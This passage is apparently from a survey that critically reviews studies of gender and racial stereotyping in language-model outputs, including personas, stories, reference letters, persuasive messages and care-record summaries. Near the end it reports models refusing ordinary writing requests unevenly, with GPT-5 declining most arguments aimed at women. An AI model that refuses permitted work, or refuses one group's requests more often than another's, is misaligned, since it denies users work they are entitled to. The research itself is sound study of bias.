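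When asked about life as a member of the group, the models' White personas gave answers that resembled outsiders' imitations significantly more than White people's own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). The same was true of nonbinary personas in 16 of 24. Black and Asian personas showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest that White people rarely mention their own race, so text that mentions whiteness often comes from other people. If so, labels can also distort how models portray a group whose identity usually goes unstated, and personas of White people are not a neutral baseline.

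### Words that contradict a stereotype

Some of GPT-3.5's distinctive words contradict stereotypes. "Independent" was distinctive only of women, and "leader" only of Black people. Cheng and colleagues see these words as a sign of marking. People usually mention a trait because it is relevant, so a writer who calls only women independent implies that independence in a woman deserves comment. Someone counting agentic words would instead conclude that the model favoured these groups. The researchers suspect that the words result from OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias.

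GPT-3.5's list for women also includes "capable", "fiercely" and "afraid", the last probably from phrases such as "not afraid to speak her mind".

The interpretation is plausible but hard to test. If both "modest" and "independent" count as signs of stereotyping, almost any difference between women and men would. The finding is also limited to certain models, since GPT-4's list for women omits "independent" and its list for Black people omits "leader". Cheng and colleagues add that "independent" was especially associated with Middle Eastern women, but for that group the word helped a classifier without passing the z-score rule. To show that a model presents independence as unusual in women, a researcher would need to check the surrounding sentences for evidence such as remarks about defying expectations.

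### Stories about a stated group

A self-description invites comments on appearance and identity, so Cheng and colleagues also collected 30 stories about each of the 15 groups and applied the same word test. Apart from explicit descriptors, the only distinctive words for the unmarked groups were "town" and "shop". References to martial arts distinguished stories about Asian people, and words such as "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard" distinguished those about marked groups, especially women of colour.

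In a story, such words affect the plot as well as the character. A woman who works hard for her dreams needs obstacles to overcome, so a favourable description can bring hardship into the plot. With only 30 stories per group, a word's frequency must differ fairly widely between groups to pass the test. The short list for the unmarked groups is therefore weak evidence that their stories were free of clichés. The story prompts also named the group.

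### How much the label explains

A model asked to portray an Asian woman can hardly avoid making her recognisable as one, because leaving out every sign of her ethnicity would arguably ignore part of the request. Some of the distinctive words may therefore show only that the model followed its instructions.

Cheng and colleagues reply that their prompts labelled every group equivalently. "A White man" is as explicit as "an Asian woman", yet words such as "heritage", "culture" and "traditional" were distinctive only of groups other than White men. Since White men also have ancestors and traditions, the presence of a label cannot by itself explain the difference.

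This reply is weakest for appearance, because pale skin and blue eyes answer a request for a White person in much the same way that dark hair answers a request for an Asian person. It is more convincing for traits such as "passionate" and "resilient", which a reader does not need in order to recognise a character as Latina or Black. Even for traits, users who name different groups may not be making equivalent requests. Writers seldom state that someone is White, whereas a user who specifies a Middle Eastern woman may well want her background to matter.

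In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang accept that identity can legitimately affect a response, because opinions on some topics differ between groups. They call a response a caricature only if it also exaggerates the group's traits at the expense of the topic. GPT-4 was especially prone to caricature on general, uncontroversial topics. Such topics give a writer little reason to bring up identity, so naming a group in the prompt does less to justify the response's focus on it. The method has no human standard for how much a response should reflect identity.

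Researchers can also replace the group label with a weaker marker, such as a name. In experiments by Lutz and colleagues, names lowered the share of stereotyped personas, although this could be only because the models failed to recognise the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared personas' answers with those of human participants. Names such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers of Black personas closer to those of Black participants than labels did, which suggests that labels themselves add some distortion.

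A model can also refuse the request, as Cheng and colleagues recommend when it cannot portray a group without stereotypes. For four of their six persona prompts, between 67% and 100% of ChatGPT's responses contained the phrase "language model", usually as part of a refusal. None of its responses to the other two did, and those personas followed much the same patterns as the other models' personas. ChatGPT's refusals therefore depended on the wording of the request, and a user could easily avoid them.

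Responses to prompts that name a group are good evidence of how a model portrays that group on request, such as for a novelist or a researcher simulating survey participants, but much weaker evidence of how it treats someone whose race or gender is incidental to the task.

### Race-coded companions

Some users of companion chatbots choose a race for their companion, so an explicit racial label is realistic in that setting. Companies also create characters with a stated race. In 2023, Meta introduced Liv, an AI profile that described itself as a "proud Black queer momma of two" and talked about fried chicken and collard greens. Critics called it a caricature, and Meta shut it down in 2025.

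Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, tested GPT-5-nano, Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B with 300 personas that combined five races, two genders, three income levels and ten age bands. Each persona completed an aggression questionnaire (scored from 29 to 145) and a submissiveness questionnaire (scored from 16 to 80) three times, rating statements such as "I can't help getting into arguments when people disagree with me".

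The table shows how many points higher or lower men of each race scored than White men of the same age and income. Brackets mark differences that were not statistically significant.

| Persona | Aggression, GPT-5-nano | Aggression, Ministral | Aggression, Qwen | Submissiveness, GPT-5-nano | Submissiveness, Ministral | Submissiveness, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | −10.3 | +9.2 | (+1.5) | +5.9 | +11.8 | +5.0 |
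| Black | (+1.1) | +21.3 | +7.7 | (−0.8) | +3.4 | (−0.2) |
| Hispanic | (−0.2) | +24.6 | +9.5 | (+0.8) | +7.9 | +3.5 |
| Indigenous | (+3.0) | +32.5 | +10.3 | (+0.2) | +7.2 | +3.3 |

Asian men scored as more submissive than White men in all three models. The study's estimates imply the same for women, with Asian women scoring 3.8 to 10.2 points above White women. This is the study's most convincing result because it matches a documented stereotype and recurs in models from three developers.

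Racial differences in aggression varied much more. Asian men scored lower than White men in GPT-5-nano and higher in Ministral. Ministral's large gaps came mainly from its low scores for White personas, which averaged 76, compared with 97 in GPT-5-nano and 94 in Qwen. For Black personas, the three models' averages were within about six points of each other.

The table covers only men, for whom GPT-5-nano's aggression scores for Black, Hispanic and Indigenous personas appear close to those for White ones. Adding the study's estimates of the extra effects of race for women puts the score for Black women 6.1 points above that for White women, with gaps of 5.1 points for Hispanic women and 9.7 for Indigenous women. The evidence that race matters more for women than for men is only suggestive, because a joint test of those extra effects fell just short of significance (p = 0.066).

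Higher scores can also be interpreted in more than one way. Ministral gave every non-White group higher scores for both aggression and submissiveness, although the two are close to opposites. All three models did the same for people on lower incomes. Wang, Shi and colleagues interpret the income result as a sign that the models associate poverty with low status. The models may instead agree more readily with any unflattering statement when they play these personas. That would not explain why GPT-5-nano's Asian male personas scored higher on submissiveness but lower on aggression.

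The researchers corrected for multiple testing. They also repeated every questionnaire and found that Qwen's aggression scores were especially noisy, with only a third of the variation coming from differences between personas. However, all the personas received the same prompt wording, and questionnaire ratings may not predict which words a companion uses in conversation.

Wang, Shi and colleagues also interviewed 12 users of companion chatbots, who chose a race for a chatbot and tried two versions of it. One version was instructed to bring up its race, and the other was instructed that it had no race. Most participants preferred the version without a race, and some felt that it played the chosen race better. Users can therefore see a racial portrayal in a chatbot's responses even when it has no instructions to provide one. But some participants were disappointed when a companion seemed no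 different from a generic chatbot, so they might not welcome a model that ignored the chosen race.

### Bedtime stories in eight languages

In *BIASEDTALES-ML*, Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied the group label to the audience instead of the character. In their prompts, a parent states a nationality, religion and social class, then asks for a bedtime story for a six-year-old boy, girl or child. The parent doesn't ask for a hero who resembles the child, so the prompt gives less reason for the hero to have gendered traits. The researchers used every combination of these details in eight languages and collected five responses to each prompt from three models, 349,920 stories in total.

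A fourth model, Qwen-3-14B, listed the adjectives describing each story's main character. The researchers then compared how often different categories of adjectives appeared in stories for boys and for girls. The two larger models, Qwen-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, used communal words more often in girls' stories than in boys' in every language.

The two models associated boys with different traits. Qwen used more words about intellect for boys, such as "wise" and "clever", most clearly in Arabic and Russian. Llama used more words about agency, such as "adventurous" and "resourceful", especially in Japanese and Spanish.

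The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, showed almost no gender difference in any category. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to its limited vocabulary, since it used generic phrases such as "family values". A score near zero can result from repetitive writing rather than equal treatment.

The study varied nationality and religion but not race. Llama-3.1-8B used "obedient" and "diligent" more often in stories for Muslim families, and affectionate and playful descriptors more often in stories for Christian families. Although "diligent" is a compliment, children in the two groups would hear about different virtues.

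Two annotators checked a sample of 800 stories and found that the text at least partly supported 85.6% of the extracted traits. They relied on translation tools for languages they did not know well. Their check does not show how many adjectives the extractor missed or whether it made more mistakes for one gender. Ouyang and colleagues report no significance tests for the categories, although nearly 5,000 stories per gender for each model and language should keep chance variation small for common words.

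The results for Swahili are the least reliable. A language detector recognised only 49% of the responses to Swahili prompts as Swahili, and only 31% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers excluded the rest, so the finding that the pattern holds in every language depends partly on a minority of the stories Llama wrote in response to Swahili prompts.

### Details that the model chooses

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) separates what the prompt specifies from what the model adds. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as being a woman, and one situation, such as going to a job interview. It asked for a story of about 200 words that would reveal other details of the model's choosing, such as the character's religion, education and work. This partly answers the objection about labels, because the prompt calls for demographic detail but does not tell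 the model to make a Jewish character rich or a nonbinary character an artist.

The researchers combined 79 attributes with 36 situations in ten languages and collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models. Three language models extracted the character's other attributes from each story. The researchers kept an association if it was significant after a correction for multiple testing and had a lift of at least 2, where

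lift = P(added attribute | specified attribute) / P(added attribute)

A lift of 2 means that the added attribute appears twice as often with the specified one as it does overall.

Le Jeune and colleagues found 1,580 such associations and asked 247 people in the UK whether they reinforce harmful stereotypes. About eight people rated each association, and 15% of the associations had a median rating of at least 4 out of 5. Each model produced 20 to 45 of these harmful associations. Recent frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score near the maximum on BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test of bias, so a good score on such a test does not guarantee that a model's stories are free of stereotypes.

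All 23 models linked nonbinary characters to the arts, 12 linked Jewish characters to finance, and only 3 linked women to administrative jobs. The study's threshold, a lift of 2, may partly explain the low figure for women. The gender prompts are divided equally among men, women and nonbinary people, so a job reaches that threshold for women only if they receive it at least twice as often as the other two groups combined. If 20% of women had administrative jobs, compared with 8% of men and 8% of nonbinary people, the overall share would be 12% and the lift only 1.67. The study would not count that association, even though women had the job two and a half times as often as men.

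About half of each model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, for example, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. But each model wrote only 36 stories per attribute in each language, so an association could easily miss the threshold in one language by chance. The attributes include geographic origin but not race, so the study cannot show how models portray Black Americans. The raters, nearly 90% of whom were White, may not have recognised stereotypes specific to other countries.

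Le Jeune and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the prompt. Encouraging diverse and inclusive characters made little difference, whereas forbidding stereotypical depictions reduced the number of associations, including harmful ones. The models could therefore write about characters with the same specified attribute without using all the stereotypes that appeared when there was no such instruction.

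## Experiments with letters, biographies and messages

Researchers have also looked for stereotypes in letters, biographies and messages, where there is less reason to mention gender or race than in a self-description. Most of the letter and biography experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 that newer ones have long since replaced. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies still use their word lists and designs.

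### Letters from a name and a few details

For their preliminary test, Wan and colleagues gave ChatGPT only a name, a gender, an age and an occupation. The 60 letters for each candidate covered every combination of five ages and 12 occupations. The table shows the odds ratio for each lexicon category. A ratio above 1 means the category was more common in Joseph's letters.

| Category | Odds ratio |
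|---|---|
| Masculine | 1.25 |
| Agentic | 1.18 |
| Ability | 1.08 |
| Leadership | 1.07 |
| Standout ("excellent", "superb") | 1.06 |
| Professional | 1.00 |
| Communal | 0.91 |
| Feminine | 0.85 |
| Personal | 0.84 |

Every category except "professional" leans in the stereotypical direction. Wan and colleagues call the associations significant, but they report no significance test for these ratios, and a rough calculation suggests that some would fail one. Even if every word were independent, a ratio of 1.18 would reach a z-score of 1.96 only if each candidate's letters contained about 280 agentic words, or nearly five per letter. A ratio of 0.91 would require about 860 communal words per candidate, or 14 per letter. The communal list has only 12 entries, so chance could easily explain the communal difference.

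The test also used only one name per gender, so it cannot separate the effect of gender from that of anything else ChatGPT associates with "Kelly" or "Joseph". In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues used 200 names, the 100 most popular for each gender in the United States over the past century. Research assistants typed each request into ChatGPT-3.5 in a fresh browser session, asking for one letter per name for each of six purposes. The researchers compared the letters on 28 measures, most of them word categories from the text-analysis program LIWC. They registered their hypotheses in advance and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct for multiple testing.

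The table shows which gender's letters contained significantly more agentic or communal language.

| Purpose of the letter | Agentic | Communal |
|---|---|---|
| Research position | no difference | no difference |
| Research position in Colorado | no difference | no difference |
| Early career award | men | no difference |
| Outstanding biological scientist award | women | women |
| Kind colleague award | men | women |
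| Hardworking and compassionate colleague award | women | women |

Communal language was more common for women in three of the six comparisons and was never more common for men. Agentic language was more common for men in some comparisons and for women in others. Chance is unlikely to explain all four agentic differences, given the 100 names per gender and the correction for multiple testing. ChatGPT apparently had no general tendency to describe men as more agentic, and a researcher who tried only one request could have reported a bias in either direction.

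Some of the differences may come from words in the requests. For example, "hardworking" is both on the researchers' list of words to avoid in a reference and in the name of one of the awards. A letter that repeats the award's name therefore scores higher on that list without adding anything new about the candidate. LIWC reports each category as a percentage of all words, so the same phrase raises the score more in a shorter letter.

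Kaplan and colleagues then requested 100 letters for Mary and 100 for James, using the early career award. Mary's letters contained more communal language than James's, but also more agentic language, whereas the comparison of 200 names had found more agentic language for men on the same request. One pair of names can therefore give the opposite result from a large sample, which is a good reason to be cautious about the results for Kelly and Joseph.

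The most consistent difference in the 200-name experiment was in clout, a LIWC score that rises with social words and falls with negations and "I". Clout was higher for women on five of the six requests. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT adopted a paternalistic tone when writing about women. But letters for women also contained more personal pronouns on four requests and more social words on five, and both contribute to clout, so these results may largely reflect one difference in style. The score also cannot show whether a letter presents the writer or the candidate as having authority.

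### Letters based on the same biography

People who want a usable letter normally tell the model something about the candidate, so in their main experiment Wan and colleagues gave the models paragraphs from Wikipedia biographies. They replaced the names and changed the pronouns where necessary to produce equal numbers of male and female versions. They collected 6,028 letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 usable ones from Alpaca, an early open model. For each letter, they calculated the share of sentences that a classifier labelled agentic, positive or formal, then compared the average shares for men and women with a t-test, which divides the difference by its standard error.

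| Model | Agentic | Positive | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10.47 | 5.93 | 1.48 |
| Alpaca | 8.42 | 1.47 | 3.04 |

Positive numbers mean the share was higher for men. Wan and colleagues report significant differences on all three measures for both models, but they counted any p-value below 0.1 as significant and used one-sided tests. The two smallest values in the table have one-sided p-values of 0.07, or about 0.14 in a two-sided test. There is therefore only weak evidence that ChatGPT wrote more formally about men or that Alpaca wrote more positively about them.

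The agentic results are much stronger. Wan and colleagues treated the letters as unrelated samples, although the letters for men and women came from the same biographies. Pairing them would have removed the variation between biographies, so the evidence is probably stronger than these values indicate. But the difference is small. With about 3,000 ChatGPT letters per gender, a value of 10.47 corresponds to roughly 0.27 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen letter for a man would be more agentic than a randomly chosen letter for a woman about 58% of the time.

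The classifier was also weak (see the section on patterns across many words). Wan and Chang later applied LABE's more accurate classifier to letters from this experiment. It labelled 57.5% of the sentences about men and 55.2% of those about women as agentic. This supports the direction of the original finding, but the difference is about a third of a sentence in a 15-sentence letter.

Another weakness of Alpaca's results is that about 30% of its responses failed a basic check, which required them to contain the word "recommend" and no long runs of repeated text. Wan and colleagues don't report the failure rate for each gender, so the remaining letters for men and women may come from somewhat different biographies.

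### Invented details

A letter writer has to say things that a biography doesn't contain, such as what the candidate is like to work with. Wan and colleagues examined whether the sentences the models made up were more biased than the rest. They used a program that judges whether one text follows from another, and treated every sentence that did not follow from the biography as invented. In their published examples, ChatGPT invented an "easygoing nature" for a woman and "natural talent" for a man with the same biography.

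Wan and colleagues then compared the invented sentences with the full letters, separately for each gender. They tested whether the invented sentences were more agentic, positive or formal for men, and less so for women. Half of the 12 tests were significant, and the researchers conclude that the models amplified gender bias when they invented details.

The other six tests suggest a different explanation. Their p-values were all 0.99 or 1.00, which in a one-sided test means the difference went clearly in the opposite direction. ChatGPT's invented sentences about women were less agentic than the full letters, as the researchers expected, but so were its invented sentences about men. The table shows the same pattern for the other measures.

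| Model | Agentic | Positive | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, women | lower | higher | higher |
| ChatGPT, men | lower | higher | higher |
| Alpaca, women | lower | higher | lower |
| Alpaca, men | lower | higher | lower |

The invented text differed from the full letters in the same way for both genders. This is what one would expect if the biographies supplied the career achievements and the models added general praise. To show amplification, the researchers would need to compare the gender gaps:

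change in gap = (men − women in invented sentences) − (men − women in supported sentences)

The published p-values don't show whether this change is positive, negative or zero.

### Race and gender in LABE

LABE extends the bare-prompt design to race and to two other kinds of text. Wan and Chang used 5,400 prompts: 2,400 for biographies, 2,400 for reference letters and 600 for reviews of professors. Each prompt contains both a name and an explicit label, as in "Jamal, a 30 year old Black male chef". The names came from ChatGPT, five for each combination of four races and two genders. They ran every prompt three times on GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

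The table shows the percentage of sentences in the reference letters that LABE's classifier labelled agentic.

| Group | GPT-3.5 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59.9 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| White women | 55.1 | 48.5 | 58.3 |
| Black men | 56.7 | 49.6 | 56.5 |
| Black women | 52.3 | 47.4 | 52.7 |
| Hispanic men | 57.6 | 54.4 | 60.5 |
| Hispanic women | 53.0 | 46.3 | 53.8 |
| Asian men | 57.4 | 54.0 | 60.8 |
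| Asian women | 52.6 | 48.5 | 57.0 |

Men received more agentic language than women of the same race in every column, and also in the biographies and professor reviews. All 36 comparisons, across three models, three tasks and four races, were in the same direction. Wan and Chang report no significance tests, and the comparisons are not independent because they share the same 40 names, but chance would still rarely produce such a consistent pattern.

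The racial results are less uniform. The models used more agentic language for White people than for Black people in all nine combinations of model and task, by 3 to 10 percentage points. But Asian people had the highest share of agentic language in three of the nine, and in GPT-3.5's reviews of professors, White professors ranked below Asian and Hispanic ones. Wan and Chang say that the models often used less agentic language for people of colour, which fits the results for Black and Hispanic people better than those for Asian people.

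Their bias score is the variance between groups in agentic minus communal language. It was usually highest when the groups were the eight combinations of race and gender, and they conclude that the models showed especially high levels of intersectional bias. Black women had the lowest agentic share in five of the nine combinations of model and task, and Hispanic women had the lowest in the other four.

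A high variance across eight groups does not necessarily mean that race and gender have a special combined effect. Because the groups are equally large, the score breaks down exactly:

eight-group variance = (4 × gender variance + 6 × race variance)/7 + interaction

In Wan and Chang's results, the separate gender and race differences account for 89% to 99% of the variance across the eight groups. The remainder is the interaction, which reflects how much the gender gap differs between races but also includes random variation. Black women ranked low mainly because the models used less agentic language for women and less for Black people. This measure gives little evidence of a further pattern specific to Black women, although a study of individual descriptors might still find one.

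Averaging scores across tasks can also be misleading. Wan and Chang call Llama 3 the most biased model because it had the highest average score, 56.8, against 45.8 for Mistral and 34.4 for GPT-3.5. But its score of 92.9 on the professor reviews raises that average considerably. Without the reviews, Llama 3 would have the lowest average, slightly below GPT-3.5. The reviews are also the smallest part of the test, with only 75 prompts for each combination of race and gender, so random variation affects them most.

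### Comparison with human writing

Wan and Chang also conclude that language models show more gender bias than human writers. The table compares the difference between men and women in the percentage of agentic sentences.

| Text | Comparison texts | GPT-3.5 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 5.1 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Professor reviews | 0.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Reference letters | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

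For biographies, the gap in human writing was larger than the gap for two of the three models. For letters, Wan and Chang could not find a public collection written by humans, so they used letters that language models had written for the 2023 study as the comparison. The row for letters therefore compares letters based on detailed biographies with letters based on a name, label and occupation. It suggests that giving a model facts about the candidate may reduce the gap, though the prompts also differed in other ways.

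Only the professor reviews support the conclusion. The human reviews came from RateMyProfessors and describe real people who may teach differently, whereas the models' professors are interchangeable. Only 447 of the human reviews were about women. The gap ranged from 22 percentage points in favour of men in accounting to 10 points in favour of women in fine arts, so the small average may hide a lot of noise.

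The three models also used agentic language less often than students did when reviewing professors of either sex. It appeared in 33% to 44% of the models' sentences about professors and nearly 80% of the students'.

### Asking the model to avoid bias

The simplest proposed remedy is to tell the model to be fair. Wan and Chang added an instruction to every LABE prompt telling the model to display "no biases in language agency across gender or race". The table shows how the results changed. The first two columns give the gap in the percentage of agentic sentences. Negative numbers mean women or Black people received more agentic language. The last column gives the average of the three variance scores.

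| Model and task | Men minus women | White minus Black | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, biographies | 4.2 → 3.6 | 5.4 → 2.7 | 50.7 → 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5, reviews | 3.3 → −2.6 | 3.3 → −3.6 | 24.6 → 37.6 |
| GPT-3.5, letters | 4.7 → 1.2 | 3.0 → −0.2 | 27.9 → 39.1 |
| Mistral, biographies | 5.4 → 3.0 | 3.8 → −0.4 | 50.6 → 24.9 |
| Mistral, reviews | 4.1 → 7.6 | 6.2 → −1.0 | 49.4 → 79.4 |
| Mistral, letters | 5.4 → 5.9 | 3.1 → 5.8 | 37.5 → 66.9 |
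| Llama 3, biographies | 4.3 → 4.1 | 4.4 → 3.9 | 37.1 → 58.9 |
| Llama 3, reviews | 5.8 → 1.5 | 9.9 → −3.0 | 92.9 → 14.1 |
| Llama 3, letters | 4.7 → 3.4 | 6.0 → 0.9 | 40.4 → 29.1 |

The overall score rose in five of the nine cases, and Wan and Chang conclude that such instructions often make bias worse. But the gap between men and women shrank in seven cases, as did the gap between White and Black people. The overall score could still rise because it also reflects differences involving other groups. In GPT-3.5's letters, for example, the instruction almost eliminated the gap between White and Black people, but the agentic share for Asian people fell to 47%, compared with about 54% for everyone else.

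The instruction therefore reduced the two gaps that people would most expect it to address, but unreliably, and it sometimes created new ones. Wan and Chang tried only one wording, and the phrase "language agency" may have given these models little guidance. The request is also hard to follow in principle, because a model writing one letter has no access to the letters it would write for other people. A model could follow a concrete instruction, such as to describe two specific achievements, within a single letter. In the StereoTales experiment, forbidding stereotypical depictions worked better than a general request for diversity, but it used stories and much newer models.

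### Messages addressed to women and men

In a letter, the demographic marker identifies the person the text describes, but two studies from 2026 used it to identify the reader. Their results show how a model addresses women and men. These results may reveal assumptions about what each gender finds persuasive, but they don't directly show which traits the model attributes to women and men.

Pauli and colleagues gave models requests such as writing a persuasive message that asks "my female coworker" or "my male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. Llama 3.3 wrote one pair of messages for a user who wanted a sibling to learn a language with them. The message to the brother said a new language could be "a game-changer" for their careers, while the message to the sister said it would be a chance to spend quality time together.

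According to the judge model, this contrast was typical of the 13 models tested. Messages to women tended to be more affectionate, polite, communal and emotional, while messages to men tended to be more direct, agentic and focused on practical goals. GPT-5 had a significantly larger overall gender gap than GPT-4.1, so newer models did not necessarily do better. The newest models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025, so the experiment cannot show how models released in 2026 behave.

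Counting single words would have revealed little of this. Pauli and colleagues list 20 words that distinguished Llama 3.3's messages to women from its messages to men. "Support" appeared 23 times for women and 15 for men, while "great" appeared 49 times for women and 64 for men. If the two sets of messages were about equally long, none of the 20 words would have a z-score much above 2.4, even before correction for multiple testing. The difference was also hard to see in individual messages, since the human annotators often disagreed about particular pairs.

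The instructions probably account for part of the difference. Pauli and colleagues told every model that it was "a skilled rhetorician who knows how to persuade different target groups". This encourages the model to adapt its message to the reader, and only the reader's gender differs between the two prompts. The direction of the difference still matches a stereotype, but the experiment cannot show how large the difference would be without that instruction.

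The problem is greater for the political arguments, because those prompts asked for an argument "targeting a female audience" or a male one. Llama 3.3 used explicitly gendered terms in 98% of its arguments for women and 73% of those for men, compared with 11% and 13% of its messages. "Family" appeared 62 times in the arguments for women and 32 times in those for men, while "freedom" appeared 14 and 35 times. Arguments against a carbon tax cited the cost of groceries for single mothers when aimed at women, and job losses in male-dominated industries when aimed at men. A user who asks for an argument aimed at women has requested some of this adaptation, so the messages are better evidence of a stereotype that the model adds by itself.

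Some models also refused to write arguments aimed at women more often than arguments aimed at men. GPT-5 refused 85% of requests for arguments aimed at women and 69% of those aimed at men. The rates for Claude Opus 4.1 were 46% and 40%. The measured gender gap for arguments does not reflect this difference because it excludes the models that refused most often.

Pauli and colleagues repeated the message experiment in 15 other languages with GPT-5-mini and found broadly the same pattern. The requests stayed in English and only the language of the replies changed, so the results may not apply to people who write to the model in those languages. The size of the gap did not correlate with gender inequality in the countries where people speak the languages. When the judge read English translations of the replies instead, the gap changed by less than 20% for most languages, but by about half for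 Vietnamese.

### Targeted climate messages

Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large for 50-word messages that encouraged people to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. The basic prompts specified only the reader's gender and age group and the position to promote. They produced 48 messages, eight per gender from each model. Prompts that also named a US region and a theme, such as patriotism or health, produced a separate set of 1,320 messages.

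In the basic messages, the odds ratio for agentic words was 4.03 for GPT-4o, 1.44 for Llama 3.3 and 4.20 for Mistral Large, where a higher ratio means more agentic words for men. The large ratios are weaker evidence than they seem because Islam adds one to every count to avoid dividing by zero, so three agentic words for men and none for women would give a ratio above 4. Islam acknowledges that the sample is too small for reliable significance tests.

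The paper's worked example of this calculation contains an error. "Driven" appears 25 times among 500 adjectives for men and 10 times among 600 for women, and the printed odds ratio is about 2.47. The correct result is

(26/476) / (11/591) ≈ 2.93

The example is hypothetical, so the mistake does not affect the findings, but anyone checking their own code against it would get the wrong impression.

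The word lists also include words that simply name the demographic group. The "masculine" category includes "man", "guy" and "dude", and the "feminine" category includes "woman", "lady" and "girl". A model asked to write a message to men will naturally address them as men, whether or not it stereotypes them.

For the larger set, Islam measured persuasive force with three features: verbs that imply control, words that express certainty, and commands. Only certainty differed significantly between messages to men and messages to women in all three models. The certainty score runs from −1, when every marker is a hedge, to 1, when every marker expresses certainty. GPT-4o averaged −0.06 for men and −0.19 for women, and the gaps for the other two models were similar. Messages to women contained slightly more commands in every model, but the difference was significant only for Mistral Large.

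The certainty result depends on a questionable decision to count "can" as a hedge, alongside "might" and "perhaps". One message to women in the lowest-scoring group says, "Together, we can power progress." Most readers would probably find that confident and cooperative rather than uncertain. If the models wrote "together, we can" more often for women, the score would count communal language as hesitation. The measure of controlling verbs also has problems, since the printed examples suggest that the program counted the nouns "storms" and "trips" as such verbs.

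Islam concludes that adding a region and a theme amplifies the differences between groups. The experiment cannot establish this for persuasive force, because Islam measured it only in messages that already had that context. Testing the claim would require several hundred basic messages from each model, scored in the same way as the messages with context.

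## Experiments that change only gender or dialect in a fixed text

Researchers can limit how much a model invents by giving it a complete text to summarise, rate or comment on, in two versions that differ only in gender or dialect. A model that writes a letter from a name and an occupation has to invent most of the candidate's qualities, and even a full biography leaves gaps for it to fill. When both versions of a text contain the same facts, a model that calls the man disabled and the woman independent has selected or worded those facts differently.

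The underlying standard is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and others defined for systems that make predictions. For every possible output y, a fair model satisfies

P(y | original text) = P(y | same text with the group changed)

A model can produce too many different summaries for researchers to compare these probabilities directly, so they compare features such as word counts. The design also requires the two versions of the text to be equivalent apart from the attribute being changed. Changing "Mrs" to "Mr" in a record of a mastectomy fails this requirement because the new record describes a very unusual patient.

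### Summaries of care records

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, applied this design to real records of older people receiving care from a London local authority. The records included "pen portraits", in which social workers describe a person's needs. Rickman kept portraits of 200 to 500 words and removed duplicates, mentions of domestic violence and references to sex-specific body parts.

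Llama 3 then corrected the spelling and punctuation of each portrait and rewrote the corrected version with the person's gender swapped. Rickman discarded any pair whose two versions differed in the number or length of their sentences, ignoring gendered words such as "woman". This left portraits of 617 people with an average age of 82.5, of whom 361 were women and 256 were men in the original records.

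Four models summarised both versions of every portrait at six length settings: BART and T5 (both 2019), and Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B (both 2024). This produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives the number of pairs as 29,616.

Rickman began with sentiment, first checking three measuring tools on the original portraits. One tool gave different scores to portraits that differed only in gender, so Rickman dropped it. An appendix to the working paper gives effect sizes of 0.33 and 0.39 for that tool, compared with less than 0.02 for the other two. Rickman then used a mixed model to compare the summaries, allowing for each person's typical sentiment and the length setting. Both remaining tools scored Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men.

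A summary can sound cheerful because it leaves out illnesses, so a positive score is not necessarily an advantage in a care record. The two tools' scores also had a correlation of only 0.09, so sentiment alone is little guide to what changed. Rickman therefore counted words on four themes, using Llama 3 and Gemma to find relevant terms in the original portraits and then editing the resulting lists by hand.

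| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma's differences in the first three themes remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and none of Llama 3's were significant. The chi-squared tests treat every word as independent, although each model summarised each version six times. If this clustering doubled the variance, Gemma's z-scores would still be about 2.8 for physical health, 2.3 for mental health and 2.1 for appearance. The tests also compare raw totals, so longer summaries for men could produce the same pattern, but this seems unlikely because the totals for subjective language are almost identical.

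For single words, Rickman required significance in two tests. One was a chi-squared test with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, or Fisher's exact test for rare words. The other was a regression of this form:

log(expected uses) = b₀ + b₁ × man + length effect + person effect

The person effect accounts for words, such as "dementia", that belong in some people's summaries and not in others. The regression assumes that the gender difference is the same for everyone, so it probably understates the uncertainty somewhat. Thirty-four words passed both tests for Gemma, 21 for BART, two for T5 and none for Llama 3. The table shows some of Gemma's words.

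| Word | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| describe | 3,295 | 1,764 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| able | 689 | 848 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| happy | 272 | 387 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

The count for "disabled" is the most lopsided but has the weakest evidence behind it. Gemma wrote six summaries of every portrait, so the 18 uses for men could come from as few as three people. The counts for "unable" and "complex" are based on many more uses. But Gemma also used "able" more often for men, so the count for "unable" is not enough to show that it presented men as less capable.

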